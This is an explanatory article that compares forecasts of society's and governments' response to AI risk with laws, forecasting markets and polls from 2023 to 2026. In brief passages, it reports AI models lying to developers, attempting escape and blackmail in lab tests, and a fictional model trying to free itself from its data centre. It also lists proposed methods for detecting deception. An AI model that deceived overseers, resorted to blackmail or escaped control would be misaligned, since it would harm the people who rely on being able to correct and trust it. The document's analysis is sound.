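# Predictions about how society and governments would respond to AI risk, compared with events from 2023 to 2026

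## The two sets of predictions and who made them

Since the early 2000s, a small group of researchers has warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. These warnings came with predictions about how the public, legislatures, courts and AI companies would behave as the danger grew. Many in the group assumed that society would ignore the danger until it was too late. Others came to expect that rules would get stricter as AI became more powerful, as had happened with many earlier technologies. There was little evidence for either prediction until late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Politicians then began to discuss extinction in public hearings, and the predictions became testable.

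Catastrophic AI risk usually means that people could use a powerful system to do enormous harm, such as designing a biological weapon, or that a system could pursue goals its makers never intended and be too capable for anyone to stop. Alignment is the research field that tries to prevent the second outcome by making AI systems do what their makers intend, even when the systems are more capable than their makers. In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that classed the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

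The institutional response matters more if alignment is hard. If alignment is easy, companies will mostly do it for their own sake, since a product that ignores instructions sells badly. If it takes years of work that no company can do without falling behind its rivals, someone has to make all of them slow down or take precautions, and governments are the obvious candidates. Predictions about the response also affect what people work on now. People who expect the risk to be neglected will try to draw attention to it, while those who expect regulation anyway will worry about its content.

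### No fire alarm

The best-known prediction of neglect came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment. Starting from a psychology experiment, he argued in 2017 that there is "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let white smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke within four minutes. When students sat in groups of three, someone reported it in only three of eight groups, even after it had filled the room, according to the social psychology textbook of CNM, a community college in New Mexico. Yudkowsky also cited a variant in which one real participant sat with two actors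 told to look unconcerned. Only 10% of those participants responded.

Psychologists call the mechanism pluralistic ignorance. People see that their neighbours look calm and conclude that nothing is wrong, while the neighbours do the same. Yudkowsky emphasised embarrassment, saying that people stay in their seats because they are afraid of looking panicky.

He concluded from this that a fire alarm gets people to leave by creating common knowledge. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false, yet people leave when they hear an alarm and hesitate when they see smoke. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

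Yudkowsky argued that AI will have no such alarm before AGI exists. Even the people closest to a breakthrough tend not to see it coming. Wilbur Wright predicted to his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a nuclear chain reaction, but he oversaw the first one in 1942. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their present tools are to use, and work at the frontier always feels hard. Any single achievement can also be explained away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier than they had supposed.

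He had tested this point on a conference panel. After most of the prominent researchers on it agreed that AGI was far away, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. He concluded that the signs of danger will always be open to dispute, and that anyone who waits until alarm is respectable will wait until it is too late.

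A second part of the argument, which Yudkowsky called the law of continued failure, applies more directly to governments. Under this law, an institution that handles the early warnings badly enough will not suddenly handle the next one well, because an institution able to do that would have handled the early ones better.

Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. He was addressing people who proposed to postpone alignment research, and he denied that there would be an agreed, unmistakable sign that AGI was near. He allowed that there might be a general panic, but he expected it to rest on terrible reasoning, perhaps set off by a film, and to focus on trivial dangers. A government that passes AI legislation therefore hasn't refuted his claim about the alarm. The legislation is some evidence against the "law of continued failure", and how much depends on whether it is any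 good.

Grace (2021), a researcher at the AI Impacts project, objected that real fire alarms do not work this way either. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She noted that Latané and Darley themselves leaned towards a slightly different explanation, in which people fail to read the smoke as dangerous when others look relaxed. She argued that groups usually escape danger as evidence accumulates, discussion escalates and a few people risk looking silly early, and that social pressure slows this process without stopping it. She did not find the process reassuring, and admitted that it did not look obviously up to the challenge.

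The CNM textbook describes a 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues, covering more than 105 studies and 7,500 participants, which confirmed that people help less when others are present. The difference shrank when the need for help was clear. So the smoke-filled room experiment is a good model of how people respond to AI risk only while the signs of danger stay ambiguous. Yudkowsky predicted that they would, which his critics doubt.

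Predictions about a fire alarm for AI also depend a good deal on how much concern an event must cause to count as one. *AI fire alarm scenarios* set the threshold at any event that leaves 90% of AI researchers sounding more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book on alignment. Its estimate, based on admittedly made-up numbers, was a 25% chance of getting neither an alarm nor an interesting story about why none came.

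### Late agreement and bad responses

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky about much else, shared much of this pessimism. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he expected no strong consensus about catastrophically risky systems until they already posed a meaningful existential risk each year. Even with a consensus, he saw a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way, a claim the fire alarm argument does not depend on. In 2019 he had put the odds that humanity would rise to a novel challenge with very large stakes at about even, but the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his confidence. He also thought that stopping the construction of powerful AI would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed in easier cases.

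Yet Christiano thought Yudkowsky was too dismissive of governments in one respect. Yudkowsky had discussed plans in which a single AI developer gains overwhelming power and uses it to keep dangerous AI from spreading. Christiano replied that states would see such a developer as a threat to their existence and would respond strongly and effectively. He thought ordinary efforts to influence policy were more promising, though their success would be historically unusual.

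Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In its twelfth chapter, they argue that people have trouble believing in a disaster even after it has begun. According to a review by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas programme, their examples are the Chernobyl reactor and the *Titanic*. Their explanations are money, the hope of glory and the optimism normal in a young science. Yudkowsky also gave the older explanation when he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that humans have "a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist".

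Two famous disasters show that denial happens but not how often, because a danger that officials catch in time seldom becomes famous. Yudkowsky and Soares give a counterexample in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement. They describe how American aviation regulators investigate every crash exhaustively and keep fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. They do not think AI can follow that path, because engineers can trace a crash to a faulty part, but nobody can yet trace an AI's misbehaviour to its cause in the same way. This difference matters because regulation by trial and error requires failures that people can survive and diagnose.

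By August 2025, AI models had lied to their developers and, in contrived laboratory tests, tried to escape or resorted to blackmail. Years earlier, some people had said that such behaviour would make the world take notice. In the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares called the actual response "a collective shrug". They expected a larger shock to produce little response or to backfire, again citing COVID as their main precedent. Experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as its source, yet governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

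*The Lemoine Effect*, another part of the supplement, proposes a reason for the muted reaction. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for saying that a chatbot was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises an alarm too early, others rightly dismiss it, and people then treat the subject as old news even though the technology keeps improving. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because people who were weighing the evidence sensibly would also react mildly to a weak signal. Yudkowsky and Soares did not forecast certain failure. They thought a minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had prepared beforehand, and they wrote the book to help bring that about.

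### Barnett's reply

In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, called the common premise "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". He found that it usually went unstated in stories where AI becomes dangerous and nobody outside a small circle of researchers does much about it. A 2022 story by Marius Hobbhahn was an exception and made the premise explicit by describing a public that forgets AI incidents as quickly as it forgets oil spills.

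Barnett thought the assumption was part of an older picture of how AGI would arrive. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team has a deep insight and its program improves itself to overwhelming power within weeks or hours. Governments would not regulate such a project because they would see no sign of it. By 2023, large companies were selling AI to the public, and Barnett considered the basement scenario very unlikely.

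He gave three reasons for expecting a serious response:

- People think ahead, and they frequently rely on the advice of well-informed experts.
- AI capabilities will grow continuously and noticeably over years, which leaves time to demonstrate failures in real models and study them.
- Not being killed by AI is a natural thing for people to care about.

As evidence, he cited the previous year's presidential executive order, international summit, congressional hearings, extinction statement and open letter calling for a pause. These all came while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. He thought language models had prompted most of this response, more than any push by worried researchers had. He predicted that regulations would become stricter and broader as systems became more capable, and he gave a probability for one example, American rules for detecting deception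 in powerful models.

All three reasons depend on gradual progress, though only the second does so explicitly. If capabilities jump, or if dangerous behaviour stays hidden until it is too late to correct, experts have less evidence to present and the public sees less to fear. The evidence was also recent, and a burst of attention in one year is consistent with either a lasting trend towards tighter rules or a passing fashion.

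Barnett still warned readers against complacency. He granted that alignment might be too difficult for any normal amount of regulation to be enough, though he saw no strong evidence of this. He also thought some problems, such as a slow drift in the values of future AIs, might go unsolved by default. He mostly feared hasty rules based on a mistaken view of the risk, and he advised putting less effort into getting regulation passed and more into designing it well. As a precedent, he cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, in which the US Congress, trying to stop piracy, also outlawed breaking digital locks for purposes that infringed nobody's copyright. Critics say that this discouraged research in cryptography.

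### Neglect, inadequacy and adaptation

These authors answered different questions, and their forecasts fall into three kinds. In a **neglect forecast**, society or governments take little or no notice of AI risk until it is too late. In an **inadequacy forecast**, institutions act, but too weakly, too late or on the wrong problem. In an **adaptation forecast**, institutions tighten rules roughly in step with what AI can do. A single substantial law is evidence against a strict neglect forecast but not against an inadequacy forecast.

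Yudkowsky's 2017 forecast is closest to neglect, though his remark about misdirected panic also has an element of inadequacy. Christiano made a milder neglect forecast about consensus and an inadequacy forecast about what would follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares described neglect up to 2025 and expected inadequacy if a shock came. Barnett forecast adaptation. He asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, which policies would still never arrive. Habryka named testing that a deceptive AI could not fool, which is purely an inadequacy forecast. Grace's forecast does not fit neatly into any of the three categories, because she expected concern to build but did not say that it would be enough.

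Some people who were very worried about AI never predicted that society would neglect the risk. One safety researcher, commenting on the post *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, recalled expecting a surge of public interest in 2022, before ChatGPT, and giving up much technical work to prepare for it. By contrast, *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* (2026) describes its author's growing doubt about an earlier assumption that a warning shot, an alarming incident short of catastrophe, would wake politicians up. The doubt arose partly because political camps no longer share the same information.

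"Pessimist" and "optimist" refer here only to views about the institutional response, because a person can be a pessimist about alignment and an optimist about governments, or the reverse. For example, MIRI (2024) reported that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than it had expected, but it still thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. A few months later, *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) described MIRI as increasingly pessimistic about alignment and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

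Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, held nearly the opposite combination of views. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Belrose argued for optimism about alignment, thought a working global pause unlikely, and feared that the system needed to enforce one would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Belrose also argued that a pause would confine safety research to weaker models, make a later sudden jump in capabilities more likely, and push development underground or into countries with looser rules.

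People disagree about whether governments have responded well to AI risk partly because they disagree about how hard alignment is. MIRI regards an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs as the minimum that would prevent disaster, and almost any ordinary law falls short of that standard. Barnett, who thought the technical problem more tractable, could count the same law as a success.

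### The main events in order

- **March 2023:** Researchers and technology executives sign an open letter for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI; Yudkowsky calls in *TIME* for an indefinite moratorium.
- **May 2023:** Heads of the leading AI companies sign the statement on extinction.
- **October 2023:** President Biden issues an executive order on AI safety.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first international AI safety summit.
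- **May 2024:** At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promise to publish policies for limiting severe risks.
- **August 2024:** The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
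- **December 2025:** Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic delays the general release of its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*.
- **June 2026:** Anthropic proposes a mechanism for monitoring and enforcing an optional pause or slowdown, Dispatches also reports.

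## How forecasts about politics can be scored

These events alone do not show who was right, because most of the predictions did not specify what would count as coming true. Forecasting contests require questions that do. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a blog post inviting questions about 2026, gives "Will Congress do a good job?" as an example of what not to ask. An acceptable version is whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on 1 December. Forecasters call the rules for judging an outcome "resolution criteria", and even careful criteria leave some unusual cases unclear. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a bet on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would lose power, under criteria that might have counted his being stuck in a lift for half an hour.

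### Why most predictions are hard to check

Forecasts that AI risk would be neglected are hard to score when they use the word "ignore", because people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it counts as ignoring the risk. After the first AI safety summit in 2023, one reader of Barnett's post wrote that a speech by the King and the presence of senior officials from 28 countries made it hard to claim that the world wasn't taking AI safety seriously. Another reader thought the summit's declaration was vague and barely touched on losing control of AI.

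Many forecasts also have no deadline. Barnett set no date for his general prediction of tighter rules. When a reader objected that his conclusion was premature, he replied that AI still had only a tiny effect on the world and that he was describing a trajectory. That is reasonable, but it means a defender of the forecast can attribute weak laws in any given year to AI not being important enough yet.

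Other forecasts depend on unstated conditions. Barnett expected substantial regulation "by default", whatever people worried about AI risk did. Several readers answered that those same people had worked hard for the policies he cited. One pointed out that his numerical forecast was about the actual world, campaigners included. Barnett saw little value in forecasting a world without them, since they would almost certainly keep intervening. But if a law passes after years of campaigning, its passage doesn't show that it would have passed anyway.

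Whether a prediction came true is sometimes a matter of opinion. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that President Trump would issue an unconstitutional executive order to ban state AI laws. In December 2025 he signed an order that, according to State of AI Report's *Federal vs State AI Regulation*, directs the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and does not try to nullify them directly. Scoring the prediction therefore requires judging whether the order is a ban and whether it is unconstitutional. The report's authors planned to grade the prediction themselves. People could also bet play money on it on the website Manifold. Under the rules of Manifold's *SOAI#10*, the authors' grade decides the bet, and if they give none, the market's creator will ask Anthropic's best AI model.

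People also remember forecasts selectively. Podcast hosts introduce Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, by citing what his 2021 forecast got right, including export controls on AI chips. Those successes are impressive, but judging a forecaster's record requires counting the misses too. One forum contributor scored a whole set of their own predictions for 2025. They did fairly well on OpenAI's safety policy, slightly overestimated public attention to AI, and underestimated AI revenue, which they expected to be about $17 billion and was about $30.5 billion.

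Counting laws is much easier than measuring what they do. In September 2024 California's governor signed a law on political deepfakes. A federal judge had already blocked its enforcement by the time MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* (2024) summarized the month's bills, but a count of new laws would still include it. Some question writers try to guard against this problem. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* excluded any version so gutted that it did essentially nothing.

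Strict criteria can cause the opposite error by excluding relevant government actions. Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) excludes export-control directives. It therefore doesn't count a directive that forced Anthropic, days before the market opened, to withdraw its two most advanced models from all customers worldwide.

### The Brier score

When a forecaster gives a probability, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write *p* for the probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

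score = (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and one that gave 100% to the wrong outcome scores 1. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

A forecaster gets her best expected score by announcing the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the chance of an event is *q* and announces *p*. Her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Lower scores are better, and the second term doesn't depend on *p*, so she does best by announcing *q*, which makes the first term zero.

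Barnett gave a 60–90% probability that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. His examples included testing a model in a simulation, questioning it after altering its weights to make it "drunk", and using a second model as a lie detector. If the country adopts such rules in time, his score will be between (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and if it doesn't, between 0.36 and 0.81. He raised the range to 75–94% if AI transforms the world before 2035.

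The forecast is still open. Barnett also posted it as a question on Manifold, where traders put it at 82% in February 2026, according to a list beside Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that collects probabilities from volunteers, were less confident about a related question. They gave a 45% chance that the United States would require accredited bodies to evaluate certain AI systems for global catastrophic risk before 2035 (*Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems by accredited bodies become mandatory*). The two questions differ because a test for catastrophic risk need not look for deception. The federal testing that began in 2026 would satisfy neither, because it rests on agreements with companies and concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, as *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming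 Models* describes.

Even a Yes might not mean the problem had been solved. One reader bet on Yes but expected that detecting and fixing deceptive AI would still be mostly unsolved in 2035.

In the second example, a commenter who found Barnett's reasoning inadequate gave about a 40% chance that by late 2025 respected AI safety people from different camps would clearly judge Biden's 2023 executive order largely unhelpful or disappointing, for instance because it had served as cover for speeding up AI. The score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if they did and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if they didn't.

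But Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, most of a year before the deadline. An expert who called it a disappointment in late 2025 might have meant that it was badly designed, or only that it didn't last. The order's lasting effects are also hard to judge. Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* reported that agencies had turned it into guidelines for their own sectors and safety requirements in government contracts, and predicted that Trump would restore parts of it. The forecast also didn't say who would judge the order, so nobody can score it with confidence.

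A question writer can set rules that account for repeal. In Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, an executive order doesn't count if the opposing party takes the White House and rescinds it within 100 days. Biden's order would not have counted, because Trump rescinded it on his first day in office.

### How formal forecasts of AI policy did

Forecasters have also answered narrower questions, some of which can now be checked. In Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), 31 people forecast whether a president would revoke or materially amend Biden's order before November 2028. They were right that one would, but the later forecasts needed little foresight, because the revocation had been expected for months, according to a law firm's alert, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025).

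California's SB 1047 was less predictable. In *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, a forum discussion, one side started from a 15% base rate for vetoes and asked why others put the chance near 50%. By the second half of September 2024, traders in Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* considered a veto the most likely outcome. In June 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* were almost evenly split on whether the state would pass such a bill that year.

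Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* were also about stronger measures, and both had a deadline of the end of 2025. The RAND question covered binding federal legislation on AI and excluded executive orders.

| Question | Forecasters | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
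|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order revoked or materially amended before November 2028 | Metaculus | 89% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Governor vetoes SB 1047 | Manifold | about 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| California passes an AI safety bill in 2025 | Manifold | 47% | Yes | 0.28 |
| US or California licences for training large models before 2026 | Metaculus | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Federal law regulating AI before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 1% | No | below 0.001 |

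These scores are good, but they overstate forecasting skill. The 1% was the last crowd forecast before the question closed, when Congress had almost no time left to act. Anyone who assumed that no new rules would pass would also have done well on most of the list, and the worst score was on the one question where new rules did arrive.

An earlier exercise had a similar miss. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the open letter calling for a pause, held a two-day workshop for about 20 professional forecasters and subject experts. Five or six people answered each question on average, so the medians are rough. The median forecast was a 15% chance that reporting of large training runs would be compulsory by 2026. Biden's order required this reporting about five months later, but it was repealed before the deadline. The forecast scores 0.72 if a temporary requirement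 counts and 0.02 if the requirement had to last until 2026.

The participants also gave a 10% chance that the United States would limit training computation by 2025. They raised it to 30% if a "moderate" AI catastrophe came first, meaning one serious enough for a senior official of a major power to express public concern. The United States set no such limits, and Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training* resolved No in January 2025. The forecast scores 0.01 if no event before then counts as a moderate catastrophe, and 0.09 if one does.

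Other forecasts from the workshop are still unresolved. Participants gave a 15% chance to limits on computation by 2027 and a 16% chance to a treaty by 2030 in which the United States and China would show each other their large training runs. They gave a 50% chance to a joint promise by three of the largest AI companies to constrain development or deployment before 2027. That forecast will score 0.25 whether or not the companies make the promise.

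Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* is another question with a deadline at the end of December 2026. In July, 820 forecasters together gave it a 21% chance. According to the summary in Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, a new requirement counts only if it binds private companies and applies because of a model's general capabilities, so a law about chatbots for children would not qualify.

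### What could count as evidence for "too late"

Evidence from before a catastrophe can't settle a claim that society will act too late, and if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to score the claim afterward. Suppose Congress passes a strict law in 2027 and nothing terrible follows. The law may have come in time, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared. If a catastrophe comes in 2035 anyway, the law was inadequate, but nobody could have established that in 2027.

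Evidence can still shift the odds that institutions will act in time, by an amount that depends on how much more likely the evidence is if they will than if they won't. Suppose a binding rule before any serious accident is twice as likely if institutions will act in time. Someone who started at even odds should then move to two to one in favor of timely action after seeing such a rule.

The most useful observations are about timing, such as whether a safeguard is in force before models gain the dangerous ability it addresses, whether governments respond faster to each new warning, and whether agencies have staff and legal powers before they need them. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that a government that starts building this capacity only once the risks are unmistakable will probably have missed its chance to act proportionately. The export-control directive of June 2026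 is mixed evidence on timing. Officials acted within days of the models' release, but not before it, and they had no settled procedure.

Scoring these forecasts is unlikely to change many minds quickly. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were sceptical of AI catastrophe and people who were concerned about it, and the two groups' estimates of its probability differed by roughly 20 percentage points. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that an answer to one of the best short-term questions they found would be expected to close about one point of that gap. The groups were disputing the risk of catastrophe, and the institutional response is only one part of that, but whether a response comes "too late" also depends on how large the risk is.

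### From a forecast to a verdict

Most of the predictions about the response to AI risk have no probability attached, so they need a verdict in words. The procedure here has five steps:

1. Start from the author's own wording and date, and class the forecast as neglect, inadequacy or adaptation.
2. Note the deadline and any conditions. If there is no deadline, judge events up to December 2026 and leave later ones open.
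3. Replace each vague term with the nearest thing that outsiders can observe, preferably something the author mentioned.
4. Record separately whether a measure passed, whether it stayed in force and what it changed.
5. Choose the verdict. A forecast **held** if events matched it and **failed** if they contradicted it. It **partly held** if one distinct part came true and another did not. It is **open** if the deadline has not passed or the evidence cannot decide.

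The main conclusion of the 2023 workshop was that meaningful American policy action on AI before 2027 was unlikely, though more likely after an AI incident. This is an inadequacy forecast, because it allows for action that achieves little. By "meaningful", participants meant action that reduces existential risk by more than a trivial amount, and nobody can measure that reduction. However, they also examined specific policies, and outsiders can check whether these were adopted. They included compulsory reporting, limits on computation, and firmware that tracks how chips are used.

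Compulsory reporting began in 2023 and lapsed in 2025. By early December 2026 the federal government had adopted neither general limits on training computation nor compulsory tracking firmware. The forecast runs to the end of the year, so its outcome is still open. If the government takes no further action by then, the forecast will have been partly right, because one of the policies was adopted, though only temporarily.

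## Public concern and the reaction to AI incidents

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI repeatedly since 2023, so the prediction that the public would be indifferent is easier to check than most predictions that society would neglect AI risk. The polls measure how worried people say they are when asked, whether they want regulation, and how many call AI a top issue or vote on it (salience). Someone who tells a pollster that AI frightens her may still not consider it when she votes.

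### Worry when someone asks

Our World in Data has cautioned that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare because most surveys are run only once. One exception is Pew Research Center's question about whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release, and has hardly changed since. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report that the share is about half and that concern is still rising among young adults.

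Bentley University and Gallup have also repeated a set of questions since 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives these results:

| Share of US adults who say | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| AI does more harm than good (ages 18 to 29) | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | 75% | 73% | 79% |

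Over the whole period, the share of adults who see more harm than good from AI fell nine points and then returned to where it started. Looking at only the last two columns would make alarm seem to be growing fast. Barnett had expected public fear to grow with AI's capabilities, but between 2023 and 2025 capabilities grew greatly while this measure of worry fell. Young adults' responses fit his expectation much better. Their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also dropped, from 30% to 20% in one year.

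Much of this worry is about jobs and electricity rather than catastrophe. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year before. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses.

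Still, people take human control of AI seriously when a pollster raises it. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. They gave protecting workers about the same priority (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was self-driving trucks, then mentioned *The Terminator*.

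AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults for the same poll in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Pew Research Center and YouGov, which polls for *The Economist*, had also asked about AI's pace earlier in the year (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026; YouGov, 2026).

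| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

All three polls found a clear majority, but they can't be read as a trend. Pew let respondents say they weren't sure, and leaving those people out raises its figure to 75%. Small changes in a question also affect the results. In early May, 69% of Independents told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, but only 59% did three weeks later in answer to a similar question (YouGov 2026). Opinion probably didn't shift that much in three weeks.

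A forecast that people would feel no concern about AI was wrong. Concern was already widespread in 2023 and has since become more common among young adults than in the population as a whole.

### Support for regulation

Majorities also want caution. When Pew asked about government regulation of AI in 2024, 58% picked "not going far enough" and 21% picked "going too far", according to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* A Fox News poll gave voters a harder choice, between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development.

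The polls' questions differ too much to show whether support has risen, but the answers do show that people who want regulation disagree about who should do it. In the Fox News poll, 28% of voters chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. A politician who agrees with the eight in ten who want care would therefore learn little from the polls about which bill to support.

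### How many people call AI a top issue

Every month, Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and may name several problems. The category closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". The share of people naming it never rose above 1% from January to July 2026, and was below half a percent in every month but April (Gallup, 2026). An earlier release shows 1% in December 2025 and less than half a percent in November (Gallup, 2026). In the July 2026 poll of 1,200 adults, 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration.

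Some people who fear that AI will take their jobs may have answered "jobs" instead of AI. There can't have been many of them, because unemployment and jobs together drew only 1% in July and never more than 3% in 2026.

Forecasters were accurate, at least in the short run. Their estimate on the Metaculus question *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* was 1.15% for the end of 2025, very close to Gallup's December figure.

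The forecasts for 2028 are bolder. Replying to Barnett's 2023 post, one reader proposed to settle part of their disagreement by checking whether 10% of Americans would consider AI the most important issue in 2028. Barnett cared less about public opinion than about how strict, well designed and broad the rules would be, and he said that a figure below 10% would not necessarily mean weak regulation. Metaculus later opened a question on the share in January 2028, *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025). The combined estimate was 19.3%, and another reading from Metaculus was 11.7%. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations predicted that AI policy would be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, though he granted that it had been "a total nonfactor" in 2024.

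Gallup's series gives some idea of how hard 10% is to reach. The share of respondents naming war in the Middle East rose from below 0.5% in February 2026 to 8% in April, during the Iran war, and fell back to 3% by July. (Another 5% named war in general in April.) Concern can therefore rise more than tenfold in two months, but even a war that dominated the news didn't bring its own category to 10%. To get there, AI would have to concern more people than the war did, or cause a lasting problem that people meet every day, as inflation does. The 10% forecast is **open**. The narrower prediction that voters would not treat AI as a leading issue has **held** so far.

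### The extinction statement

Prominent people voiced concern about AI risk much earlier than voters did. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". The signers included the heads of three leading AI companies, hundreds of academics, Bill Gates, Congressman Ted Lieu, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did not sign.

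The May 2023 statement on extinction risk is good evidence against one part of the "no fire alarm" argument, the claim that fear of embarrassment would keep people from voicing concern about AI. After the statement, nobody who raised the risk of extinction had to be the first respectable person to do so. The statement is weaker evidence that anyone would act, because it named no policy and committed the signers to nothing. The companies whose leaders signed it went on building more powerful models.

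### Do people forget AI incidents?

The 2022 story that Barnett singled out for its forgetful public is by Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. In the story, someone uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about a thousand people. Another model tries to start a cult that would free it, then tries to escape its data centre. A medical model hacks a computing cluster and contacts strangers to recruit them for an experiment. People are concerned each time, but even incidents that cause billions of dollars of damage stay in the news for only a few days. Hobbhahn's explanation was that AI had changed, but news consumers and the incentives of news producers had not.

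Stefan Schubert, a philosopher who coined the term "sleepwalk bias" in 2016 for the assumption that humanity will not react to large risks, found this implausible. He replied that people understand oil spills and that one spill gives them no reason to expect a wave of others. He argued that an AI incident would involve a new and poorly understood technology that becomes much more powerful every year, so people would take it as a sign of worse to come.

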